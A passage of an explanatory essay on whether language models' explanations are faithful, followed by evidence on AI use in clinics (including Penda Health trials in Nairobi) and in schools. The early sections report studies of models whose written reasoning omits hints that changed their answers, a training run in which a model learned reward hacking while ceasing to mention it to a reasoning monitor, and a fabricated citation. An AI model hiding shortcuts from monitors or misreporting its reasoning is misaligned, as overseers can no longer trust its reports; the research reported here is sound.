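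The replacement model only approximates the original, and the researchers fill the gaps with error terms that nobody can interpret. It also copies the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, without explaining them. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They published mainly the successes, so the addition example shows that a model's account of itself can be false but not how often.

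### Four things people call an explanation

Tracing is the least familiar of four things that people offer as a language model's explanation. Each needs a different test of faithfulness.

| Kind | What the reader gets | A test of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | text the model produces before its answer | plant a hint that changes the answer, and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
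| Justification afterwards | reasons the model gives once it has answered | see whether the reasons help people or programs predict its answers to similar questions |
| Cited sources | documents that may support the answer | remove or alter a document, and see whether the answer changes |
| Tracing | a partial diagram of internal steps | suppress a step inside the model, and see whether the answer changes as predicted |

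Unlike a justification written afterward, reasoning that a language model writes before its answer can affect that answer, because the model generates each word based partly on the words before it. But the answer can also depend on something the written steps leave out.

### Planting a hint

Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice chemistry question. Researchers ask the question again, adding that a professor favours C, and the model switches to C. If its written reasoning covers only the chemistry, it leaves out the professor's opinion, which changed the answer.

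In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion, the model's own supposed earlier answer or a leaked answer key. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7 and 89.9 percent of the time, depending on the model.

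These rates are higher than earlier ones, but Young used different hints and a different way of judging the reasoning. According to Young, Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 percent, although the model had not improved between the two studies.

How often models appear to acknowledge a hint depends on how acknowledgment is measured. A second study of the same experiment, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), searched for keywords instead of having another language model judge the reasoning. When models followed the professor, words such as "professor" or "expert" appeared in the reasoning or the answer in almost 98 percent of cases. The judge had counted only 53.9 percent of such cases as acknowledging the hint. A model can mention the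 professor without attributing its answer to the professor's opinion, and the keyword search counts those mentions too. Comparing models within one study is therefore safer than quoting any single rate as the faithfulness of language models.

The keyword study is more useful for comparing the reasoning with the answer the user sees. It covered 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

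| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
| Reasoning does not | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

In more than half the cases, someone who read only the answer would have missed an influence mentioned in the reasoning. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was the extreme case. Its reasoning mentioned the hint 93 percent of the time, but none of its 819 answers did. Some models may have chosen the wrong answer without the hint's help, so we can't treat every omission as concealment.

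*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such hints significantly more often than ordinary language models do. But the rate depends heavily on the kind of hint. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6 percent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. Its explanations would therefore be useful to an auditor looking for harmful hints, but a teacher who used them to check whether the model had solved a problem or found the answer somewhere would be badly misled.

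### Shortcuts that went unmentioned

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Developers often reward a model automatically, for instance when its program passes a set of tests, and the model may learn to pass the tests without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. If the model mentions the shortcut in its reasoning, somebody can catch it, and developers may be tempted to penalise the model for what it wrote.

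Google reports that a penalty of this kind accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why the company does not penalise what its models write there. During a small training run, the use of hacking-related terms fell by 61 percent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

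Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end. The number it mentioned in its reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have wrongly reported that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. The run was small and did not produce any model that Google released, so the exact percentages may not apply to commercial systems. But any company that trains its models to produce acceptable-looking reasoning may lose the evidence it was looking for in that reasoning.

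### Predicting the next answer

A doctor who asks why a model expects heart disease may want to know whether it would have answered differently about a younger patient, without caring about its internal steps. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' explanations help predict such differences. They gave 18 language models short descriptions of people, mostly from real datasets, and asked for yes-or-no judgements, such as whether the person had heart disease. Other language models then predicted each model's answer about a slightly different person, first without its explanation and then with it.

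The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 80 percent of the time without explanations and 86 percent with them, the score is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30 percent. Explanations improved predictions for every model, with scores from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations of the same answers by other models, even stronger ones, so they seem to contain some information that other models lack.

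However, between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry straight on and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Cases like this were not typical, though. In judgements about people's incomes, changing a person's education or occupation was more likely to expose a misleading explanation than changing their race or sex.

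Mayne and colleagues' results are compatible with the addition example, because they concern whether an explanation helps predict a model's answers, while the addition example concerns whether it describes the method the model used. The explanation about carrying the 1 would easily pass a prediction test, since both it and the model's real method lead to the answer 85 for 47 + 38. The two would predict different answers only where one of the methods fails. An explanation that predicts a model's ordinary answers well can therefore still be poor at predicting its mistakes.

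Tools that read a model's internals have not yet done better on this kind of test. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviour from language models and looked for its causes by editing the prompts. Google's Gemma model, for example, misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30, so the original names were apparently the cause.

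The researchers then gave an AI agent the original conversation and asked it to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features. None of the tools improved the predictions. Their output almost always included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool described the prompt feature as the cause of the behaviour in only 0.6 percent of the cases where it was.

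Karvonen and colleagues did not test the tracing method used on 36 + 59, and they barred the agents from intervening in the model, as Lindsey and colleagues do to confirm their diagrams. Still, the easiest way to find out whether the input names mattered was to change them and run the model again, which broadly fits Shen's argument for testing.

### Sources and fluent mistakes

When a model cites a source, readers can check its answer against something outside the model. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) distinguishes two ways a citation can fail. The model may invent a source, or it may attribute a claim to a real source that does not contain it. The paper mentions an American law professor whom ChatGPT falsely listed as a sexual harasser, citing a Washington Post report that did not exist. Anyone who looked for the report could have discovered that it was invented.

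If a model cites a source that exists and supports its claim, the reader has good reason to believe the claim but still doesn't know whether the model used the source. The model could have produced the answer from its training and then found a document that agreed. If the model searched for documents before answering, researchers can test this by removing one and running the model again. Readers also can't tell from a sound citation which contrary sources the model left out.

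Li and colleagues fear that most users don't check a language model's answers at all. They argue that fluent, confident text leads people to trust it without good reason, and that greater accuracy can make this worse because people stop looking for errors. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 answers out of 100 wrong and users check half of its answers, so they miss 5 errors. If the chatbot improves to 6 errors but users stop checking, they miss all 6. But the effect depends on how much less people check. If they still checked a quarter of the answers, they would miss only 4 or 5 errors, and the more accurate chatbot would be slightly safer.

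Li and colleagues support this with theory, not an experiment. The imaging experiments give their worry some indirect support, because clinicians often followed wrong advice even when it came with an explanation. However, those experiments did not measure how much a chatbot's fluency adds to this tendency.

### Checking an answer without understanding the model

The reply about carrying the 1 was a false account of what the model did, but it does show that 36 + 59 is 95. A reader can follow each step and confirm the answer without knowing anything about the model. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish explanations from justifications, and by that distinction the reply justifies the answer without explaining how the model reached it.

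For many uses, checking the answer is enough. A lawyer can look up a cited case, and a programmer can run the code. Checking works best when it is much easier than producing the answer and the checker has the time and knowledge. It works badly for forecasts. If a model estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack at 22 percent, reading the answer cannot confirm the number, and one patient's outcome is only weak evidence of whether it was right.

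Checking an answer also shows only whether that answer is right. A person who confirms that 95 is correct learns little about whether the model will add two long numbers correctly. To judge that, they need either a record of the model's performance on similar sums or enough understanding of its method to predict where it fails. An organisation that plans to let a model act without a person checking each answer needs one of these, and it can't get either from readable justifications of the answers.

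### Amodei's argument

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the best-known case for understanding the model itself. In an April 2025 essay quoted in *Tracing Thought in Language Models*, he wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" and called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. He argued that opacity keeps AI out of high-stakes uses because developers cannot set firm limits on what a model will do, and in some settings even a few mistakes could cause great harm. He hoped better tools for seeing inside models would let developers set such limits.

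The argument is stronger for language models than for a program that reads mammograms. A mammography program has one kind of input and output, so researchers can test it on 100,000 women much like those it will serve, but people can type anything into a language model. Even when the uses are known, testing is a slow way to rule out rare but serious errors. If a model makes no serious errors in 3,000 representative tests, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 1,000. That would mean 1,000 serious errors in a million uses, assuming those uses resemble the tests.

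But present methods can't supply the missing limits either. To rule out a dangerous behaviour by inspection, researchers would need to know that they had found every mechanism that could produce it. A method that gives insight into only a quarter of prompts, and even then into a small part of the model's workings, falls far short of that. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their medical example does not show that such tools are advanced enough for people to trust a model's medical answers without an expert. Tracing is valuable because it can reveal a fault that nobody had thought to test for, but finding one does not show that there are no others.

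Amodei's claim about adoption is also open to doubt. England's health service is waiting for a trial of AI-assisted mammography rather than an explanation of it, and hundreds of American hospitals turned on Epic's sepsis model without waiting for either. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) takes a view close to Amodei's, but it lists false statements and bias alongside opacity among the problems that hinder the use of language models where safety matters. A hospital may therefore turn down a chatbot mainly because it sometimes invents facts, not because it is opaque.

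To separate the two causes, we would need to see what institutions do with a language model that is still opaque but makes very few serious mistakes in the work they want it for. If they still refused to use it until somebody could explain how it works, Amodei would be right about what holds them back. If they adopted it because of its test results, opacity would not have been the obstacle, though better tracing might still make the model safer.

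## Language models in medical practice

Many American doctors already use language models without knowing how the models reach their answers. The American Medical Association found early in 2026 that 39 percent of physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care, but only 17 percent used it to help with diagnosis. Nobody can follow the model's inner workings in either case, so opacity alone cannot explain the difference.

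### Which tasks doctors hand over

In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 1,342 physicians reported which of 17 uses of AI they "currently incorporate" into their practice.

| Task | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Documenting billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
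| Summarising a patient's chart | 12% | 28% |
| Drafting replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

According to the AMA's summary, over 80 percent of physicians use AI, but that figure includes the 9 percent who were unsure what their practice offered. Without that group, 72 percent of physicians reported at least one use, up from 48 percent in 2024.

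The question was about AI in general. Most of the tasks in the table involve writing or summarizing text, which language models do, but assistive diagnosis could also mean a program that analyzes scans. The question also did not distinguish tools a hospital had bought from chatbots that doctors use on their own. When the AMA asked doctors about patient privacy, 71 percent were concerned about AI tools from outside their institution, compared with 42 percent for tools their institution provided.

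Patients mostly use AI on their own, and doctors hear about only some of it. About a third of American adults have used chatbots for health information, according to KFF polling. In the AMA survey, 30 percent of physicians thought most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8 percent said most of their patients told them about it.

### What doctors say they need

The AMA also asked how important each of 21 attributes would be to the adoption of AI tools. Validation of safety and efficacy by a trusted body, with monitoring over time, was important to 88 percent, and assurances about data privacy to 86 percent. The other top requirements were a channel for reporting problems, coverage by standard malpractice insurance, and smooth integration with patient records. The AMA does not list explanations of a tool's output among the top requirements. Only 44 percent thought it important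 that other physicians they knew were using the tool.

In another question, physicians ranked seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. They ranked clear liability rules first. None of the seven actions would have required an explanation, so the ranking provides little evidence about how explanations affect trust or adoption.

The AMA survey fits the view that trust depends on accuracy better than the view that it depends on openness, though doctors wanted someone else to vouch for the accuracy. When 422 of them chose the kinds of evidence they look for, half picked peer-reviewed literature and 40 percent picked American clinical trials. But like the Stanford physicians in 1981, they could call almost everything important without having to give up one thing for another.

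### What clinicians mean by understanding

All 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians in a study at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta rated transparency as important or very important, according to *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*. While 79 percent agreed that understanding an AI's output increases trust, only 47 percent agreed that AI provides reliable insights.

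The gap between those two figures is weaker evidence that trust depends on transparency than the researchers suggest, since a clinician could doubt AI's reliability for reasons that no explanation would remove. Many of the doubts raised in the interviews concerned the data. An emergency physician complained that "there's a lot of garbage when it comes to vital signs". An explanation would not correct a false blood pressure reading, although it could show the doctor that the program had used it.

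Of the 22 respondents who had used AI in practice, 12 cited insufficient training as an obstacle, 12 cited a lack of trust in the recommendations, and 7 cited disruption to their work. These are small numbers from one health system, and the survey covered all AI decision support, not only language models.

The Emory interviews give a better idea of what clinicians want to see. The researchers showed 11 people mock alerts recommending a different intravenous fluid for a patient with an infection. Seven preferred a full explanation with a link to the supporting study, and two wanted a short message with a link.

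A doctor who followed that link could check whether the fluid helps patients of a certain kind. The study would not show why the algorithm classified this patient as one of them, so the doctor would still rely on the algorithm for that step.

Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and what to do in response. The clinicians largely left questions of trust to their institutions, but said they had little support when an output was uncertain or wrong. These findings give little support to either side of the debate, because the clinicians were not mainly asking for technical details or error rates.

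Sixteen HIV care providers in South Carolina tried a mock-up that displayed a patient's risk of treatment failure and the factors behind it. Wu, Vera and colleagues report in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* that the providers interpreted the predictions through clinical indicators they already knew and considered patients' social circumstances central to judging risk.

When clinicians ask for an explanation, they may want evidence that a treatment works, the facts about the patient that prompted the advice, or instructions for using the tool. Sources they can check provide the evidence. A language model can often provide the facts about the patient by pointing to something in the patient's notes, which the doctor can confirm without knowing whether the model's stated reason reflects how it produced the advice.

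### A second pair of eyes in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. In February 2024 it added AI Consult, a button in its records system that sent the notes from a visit to an OpenAI language model and returned advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use of the tool rose from 4 to 47 percent of visits in eight months.

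Clinicians could choose between a short summary and a longer "comprehensive" answer with more reasons, more background and some teaching. Neither described the model's inner workings. In a busy clinic, clinicians chose the summary for 61 percent of requests and the longer answer for 15 percent.

Their complaints were mostly about errors and delays. The model sometimes recommended drugs that were unavailable in Kenya or departed from Kenyan guidelines, and it mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. The internet connection was unreliable too.

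Clinicians also tended to skip the tool when a case looked familiar, which is a problem if the resemblance is misleading. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians’ interactions with AI* cites research suggesting that clinicians are generally good at recognising problems at the limits of their expertise. Obong’o and colleagues were less confident of this and recommended a tool that runs without a clinician having to ask.

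Penda's second version, introduced in January 2025, checks the notes automatically as the clinician fills them in. It shows a green tick if it finds no concern and a yellow bell if it has advice. A red alert marks a serious concern, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing. The yellow and red messages include a reason and a suggested action.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which an automatic alert mattered. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. She then saw a yellow box with advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a whoosh, and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri would have had no reason to press a button for advice about a cold, but once the alert appeared, she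 could test it with a stethoscope.

### Fewer errors, according to the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the new version in nearly 40,000 visits. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to it. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI.

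The study gives the relative reduction in each kind of error and the number of visits needed to prevent one error. For diagnosis, the tool prevented one error in every 18.1 visits, or 5.5 per 100. Since that was a 16 percent reduction, the error rate without AI must have been about 5.5 / 0.16, or 35 per 100 visits. The same calculation gives the rates for the other kinds of error.

| Kind of error | Without AI | With AI | Relative reduction |
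|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They could judge only what clinicians had written down. Clinicians with AI wrote longer notes, partly because the tool prompted them to, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care.

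### Why clinicians ignored the alerts at first

Penda also ran the tool silently for the clinicians without access, which let it count the alerts they would have seen. At the start, 35 to 40 percent of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so the clinicians with access were doing hardly any better than those without.

Penda's managers reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good. When they watched clinicians at work, they found that the system had slowed badly because so many people were using it at once. Some clinicians also wrote their notes late, so a warning about a prescription could arrive after the patient had gone to collect the medicine.

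Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Managers coached clinicians to write notes during the visit, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, and told each clinician how their share of unresolved red alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits with an unresolved alert fell to 20 percent in the AI group and stayed at about 40 percent in the other. The reduction in treatment errors rose to 12.7 percent, from 4.3 percent in the first month, when it could have been chance.

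The underlying model, GPT-4o, was as opaque after these changes as before. Its advice may have improved a little, because Penda was still adjusting the model's instructions during the first month. But the main changes were in speed, timing and attention from managers. Penda made them together, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

The higher use is also imperfect evidence of trust, because clinicians who know that a manager is counting unresolved alerts have a reason to resolve them even when the advice seems wrong. In an anonymous survey, every respondent with access to the tool said it improved their care, but only 63 percent of those with access replied.

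### Did patients do better?

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial that began at Penda four days after that study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. This time there were no extra incentives to use the tool.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death and unresolved symptoms. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0 percent). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

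Michigan Public reports a "23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. Before adjustment, treatment had failed for slightly more patients in the AI group than in the other group, though the reported decrease could give the opposite impression. The adjustment was reasonable because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics, with one clinic supplying 23 percent of the AI group's patients and 9 percent of the others.

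Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, says treatment failure is so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference. A hospital that puts accuracy first and requires proof of better health before using such a tool might wait a very long time for that proof.

In the trial, expert reviewers were more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used AI. However, clinicians with and without AI were about equally likely to use antibiotics correctly for fever and to diagnose high blood pressure. The evidence that the tool improves records is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves care.

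The reviewers also examined 1,000 outputs that had triggered red alerts.

| Reviewers' verdict on the advice | Outputs |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 of these cases, partly followed it in 573 and ignored it in 232. Bad advice cannot explain many of the cases where they did not fully follow it, because 92 percent of the advice was at least mostly sound. The model also gave a reason with every red alert.

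But sound advice may not be very useful. Njeri told Michigan Public that the recommendations were helpful about half the time and rarely wrong. In Korom and colleagues' survey, one clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. A reviewer who reads the notes later has more time than the clinician did but has not met the patient.

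### An accurate tool that doctors stopped opening

Emergency doctors' use of a similar tool, SHAKED, fell from 68 to 30 percent over four weeks, although experts judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, tested the tool, which combines several language models, in a hospital emergency department. The study followed 1,138 patients in two units, one of which had the tool. Yesil (2026) summarises the results in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*.

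The odds that a doctor would open the tool also fell by 28 percent with each additional hour of a shift. A doctor who opened it for half of all patients at the start of a shift would open it for roughly one in five after four hours (odds of 0.72⁴, or about 0.27 to 1).

Yesil attributes the fall in use to fatigue, which is plausible, but the figures show only when use fell. Use might also have fallen because the department was busier later in shifts. Tiredness within a shift does not obviously explain the decline from week to week, and doctors may have found that the tool did not save them much time. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

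Opacity probably does not explain why doctors used the tool less after the first week, because it was no easier to understand during that week. The study is also evidence against the idea that accuracy is enough to keep people using a system. Doctors continued to use the tool to some extent, and their odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

### What the error rates leave out

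In these studies, the rate of bad advice was 4.2 percent for Penda's red alerts and 1 percent for SHAKED. The two figures come from different tasks and different reviewers, so they do not show that SHAKED is safer. Reviewers checked only 100 of SHAKED's outputs, so its true rate could plausibly be as high as 5 percent. GPT-4o is much older than the best models of late 2026, and Agweyu and colleagues expect newer versions to do better.

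Reviewing an AI's advice cannot reveal problems the AI failed to mention. Korom and colleagues' data give some idea of these problems, because the physicians in their study rated visits regardless of which colour the tool had shown.

| Tool's final verdict | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

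Errors were about twice as common after a red rating as after a green one, so the colours were informative. But the physicians found a treatment error in a third of the visits the tool had marked green. They may have been strict, and they often disagreed with one another. Even so, a clinician would be wrong to treat the green tick as clearance. As with the sepsis model, when the tool misses a problem, there is no alert for anyone to question.

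Penda's safety reports from the 2025 study included three cases in which the tool failed to suggest a safer alternative, one of which involved a drug that should not be used in early pregnancy. They included no cases in which the tool's advice caused harm. The randomised trial also found no harm from the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

The Penda results don't show how clinicians would respond to dangerous advice from a language model, because nobody deliberately inserted any. In Choudhury and colleagues' written cases, clinicians accepted half of the wrong recommendations. If clinicians at work accept wrong advice anywhere near as often, a low error rate protects patients more reliably than a clinician's power to overrule the tool.

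### Error or opacity, task by task

Opacity seems to limit the use of language models for note-writing very little. A doctor who was in the room can check the draft against what the patient said without knowing how the model produced it. In the AMA survey, 57 to 58 percent of physicians were enthusiastic about documentation uses, but only 28 percent had adopted them. The gap seems to reflect a shortage of suitable tools more than a lack of trust, though privacy is a concern because the notes are about identifiable people.

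When doctors use a language model to look up research, the main danger is an invented or misreported fact. A guideline they can open therefore gives them most of what they want from an explanation, provided it is the right guideline, as the clinicians in Nairobi pointed out. Checking takes time, so a doctor who has to verify every sentence might as well search without the model.

Diagnosis is harder to judge. A doctor often cannot confirm a suggested diagnosis on the spot, and a mistake can be serious, so both the error rate and the missing explanation matter more. Both sides of the debate would predict the low use of language models for diagnosis. At Penda, however, clinicians acted on an opaque model's diagnostic advice once it arrived in time, which suggests that opacity is not an absolute barrier. It helped that the advice, unlike a bare risk score, often referred to something they could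 check, such as a heart rate.

When a model drafts a reply to a patient's message, the doctor can correct the draft before sending it. Patients who consult a chatbot directly have no doctor checking its answers, and they are usually less able to spot a mistake. Most physicians in the AMA survey were comfortable with patients asking AI about medicines and side effects, but 49 percent would never or rarely want them to use it to interpret pathology results. Doctors have little control over this, since a patient who can read the results online can paste them into a chatbot before the doctor calls.

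## Language models in schools and universities

Even a correct answer from a language model can do harm in education, because a student who copies it may learn nothing. Teachers therefore have to judge a tutoring program both by how often it is correct and by what students can do without it.

### Use and worries

About 90 percent of 1,100 American college students in a 2025 survey used generative AI, for tasks such as drafting assignments and clarifying difficult concepts, according to The Laconia Daily Sun. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American policy group, reported in *Hand in Hand* (2025) that 85 percent of teachers and 86 percent of school students had used AI during the 2024–25 school year. Both surveys count anyone who used AI at all, so they are weak evidence of how much people depend on it.

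Students and teachers have different worries. In the Higher Education Policy Institute's *Student Generative AI Survey 2025*, which covered 1,041 British undergraduates, about half said the risk of being accused of cheating put them off using AI, and about half said the same of false results. In the American survey, about 70 percent of teachers worried that AI weakens students' critical thinking. People could have all of these worries even if they could see every step a program took. But the fear of being accused is partly about opacity, because the accusation may come from another AI program that gives no reasons.

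Schools adopted language models before anyone knew much about their effects. K-12 Dive quotes a researcher who described American school districts as "flying blind", because the best data they had were surveys and teachers' anecdotes. Larger randomised trials have since begun to appear.

### Three trials of AI tutors

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and the organisation Fab AI, reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the mathematics classes to use the Gemini model in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic, the pupils worked through it with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Gemini mostly asked guiding questions, and only 2 percent of its messages gave a solution outright.

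The classes with Gemini scored 0.26 standard deviations higher, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Google was testing its own product, but an outside company wrote and scored the tests without knowing which classes had used it. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. The gain was about 0.35 in grade 8, but grade 7 pupils scored slightly lower with Gemini than without. Pupils who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while those who started one below gained about 0.06.

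The American trial was longer and found smaller effects. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied remedial mathematics sessions in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years. They randomly assigned some grades in each school to use the practice site Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints instead of answers. The other grades kept their usual lessons, many of which also included practice software.

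Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. Oreopoulos and Low doubt that the tutor caused much of the gain, because the gain per hour of practice was within the range other researchers had estimated for Khan Academy without AI. Nearly every pupil tried Khanmigo, but the median pupil sent it a message in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many of the others were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions or clicks on suggested prompts.

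In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor's chat window open automatically. Pupils' use of it did not detectably change, so having to click to open it was probably not what had stopped them. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen student, but that most students don't use it that way. Another AI tutoring programme had even less success. Its students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, according to LA School Report, instead of the expected two 30-minute sessions.

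The third trial seems to show harm. The University of Maryland had built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o that draws on each course's materials. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the provost asked for a study before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students. This roughly follows the accuracy view, since the university wanted to know how the tool affected students and did not wait for an explanation of how it worked.

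In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly gave half of 30 instructors access to the AI tutor for their classes. Compared with sections of the same course without access, sections with access had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower and participation in online activities, such as quizzes and discussions, 0.90 standard deviations lower. Across all the courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower with access, but this difference could more easily be due to chance.

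| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763, in grades 7 and 8 | remedial pupils in 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Length | eight weeks | two school years | one semester |
| Effect of access | +0.26 SD | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year | −0.37 SD in sections of the same course |
| Use of the tutor | 69% reached 12 hours | median pupil messaged it in 17% of sessions with a mistake | about 15% ever used it |

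The last cell makes it hard to believe that tutoring caused the Maryland result. Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15 percent of students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40 percent of those used it in a single session. If the whole fall in grades had come from the students who used it, their grades would have had to drop by 0.37 / 0.15, or about 2.5 standard deviations, which would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1 percent.

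Access might have affected non-users indirectly, for example if instructors with the assistant ran their courses differently. But each group had only 15 instructors, so a few strict markers could also have produced much of the difference. The assistant also barely acted as a tutor, because it gave direct answers by default and only two instructors ended the term with the setting that guides students towards an answer.

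### Accuracy, opacity or neither

None of the trials varied how accurate the tutor was or how well it explained itself, so none can isolate the effect of either. But opacity is a poor explanation for why the results ranged from a clear gain to an apparent loss, because nobody could follow the inner workings of any of the three models.

Accuracy could have mattered more, since the pupils in Sierra Leone had newer models than the Maryland students. But a tutor's accuracy cannot matter much where students hardly use it. Pupils consulted Khanmigo in 17 percent of sessions with a mistake. If it had misled them in 5 percent of the sessions in which they consulted it, its errors would have affected fewer than 1 percent of sessions with a mistake.

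The results fit better with how the pupils used the tutor. In Sierra Leone a teacher planned the lesson and had every pair of pupils use Gemini, while in Tennessee the pupils had to ask for help themselves. The comparison is loose, because the Sierra Leone result also includes the effects of pair work and structured lessons. Google's team nonetheless reached a similar view. They do not expect better accuracy or explanation to be enough to help weaker pupils, and they suspect that motivation and literacy are the main barriers.

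The Sierra Leone teachers also showed that people can rely on a system they do not understand. In focus groups with 16 to 20 of them, ten spoke warmly of Gemini, and one reported using it to prepare lesson notes "almost every blessed day". Six expressed misconceptions about AI. The teachers had reasons to speak well of Gemini, because they had just taken part in a Google-backed trial that brought scarce devices to their schools.

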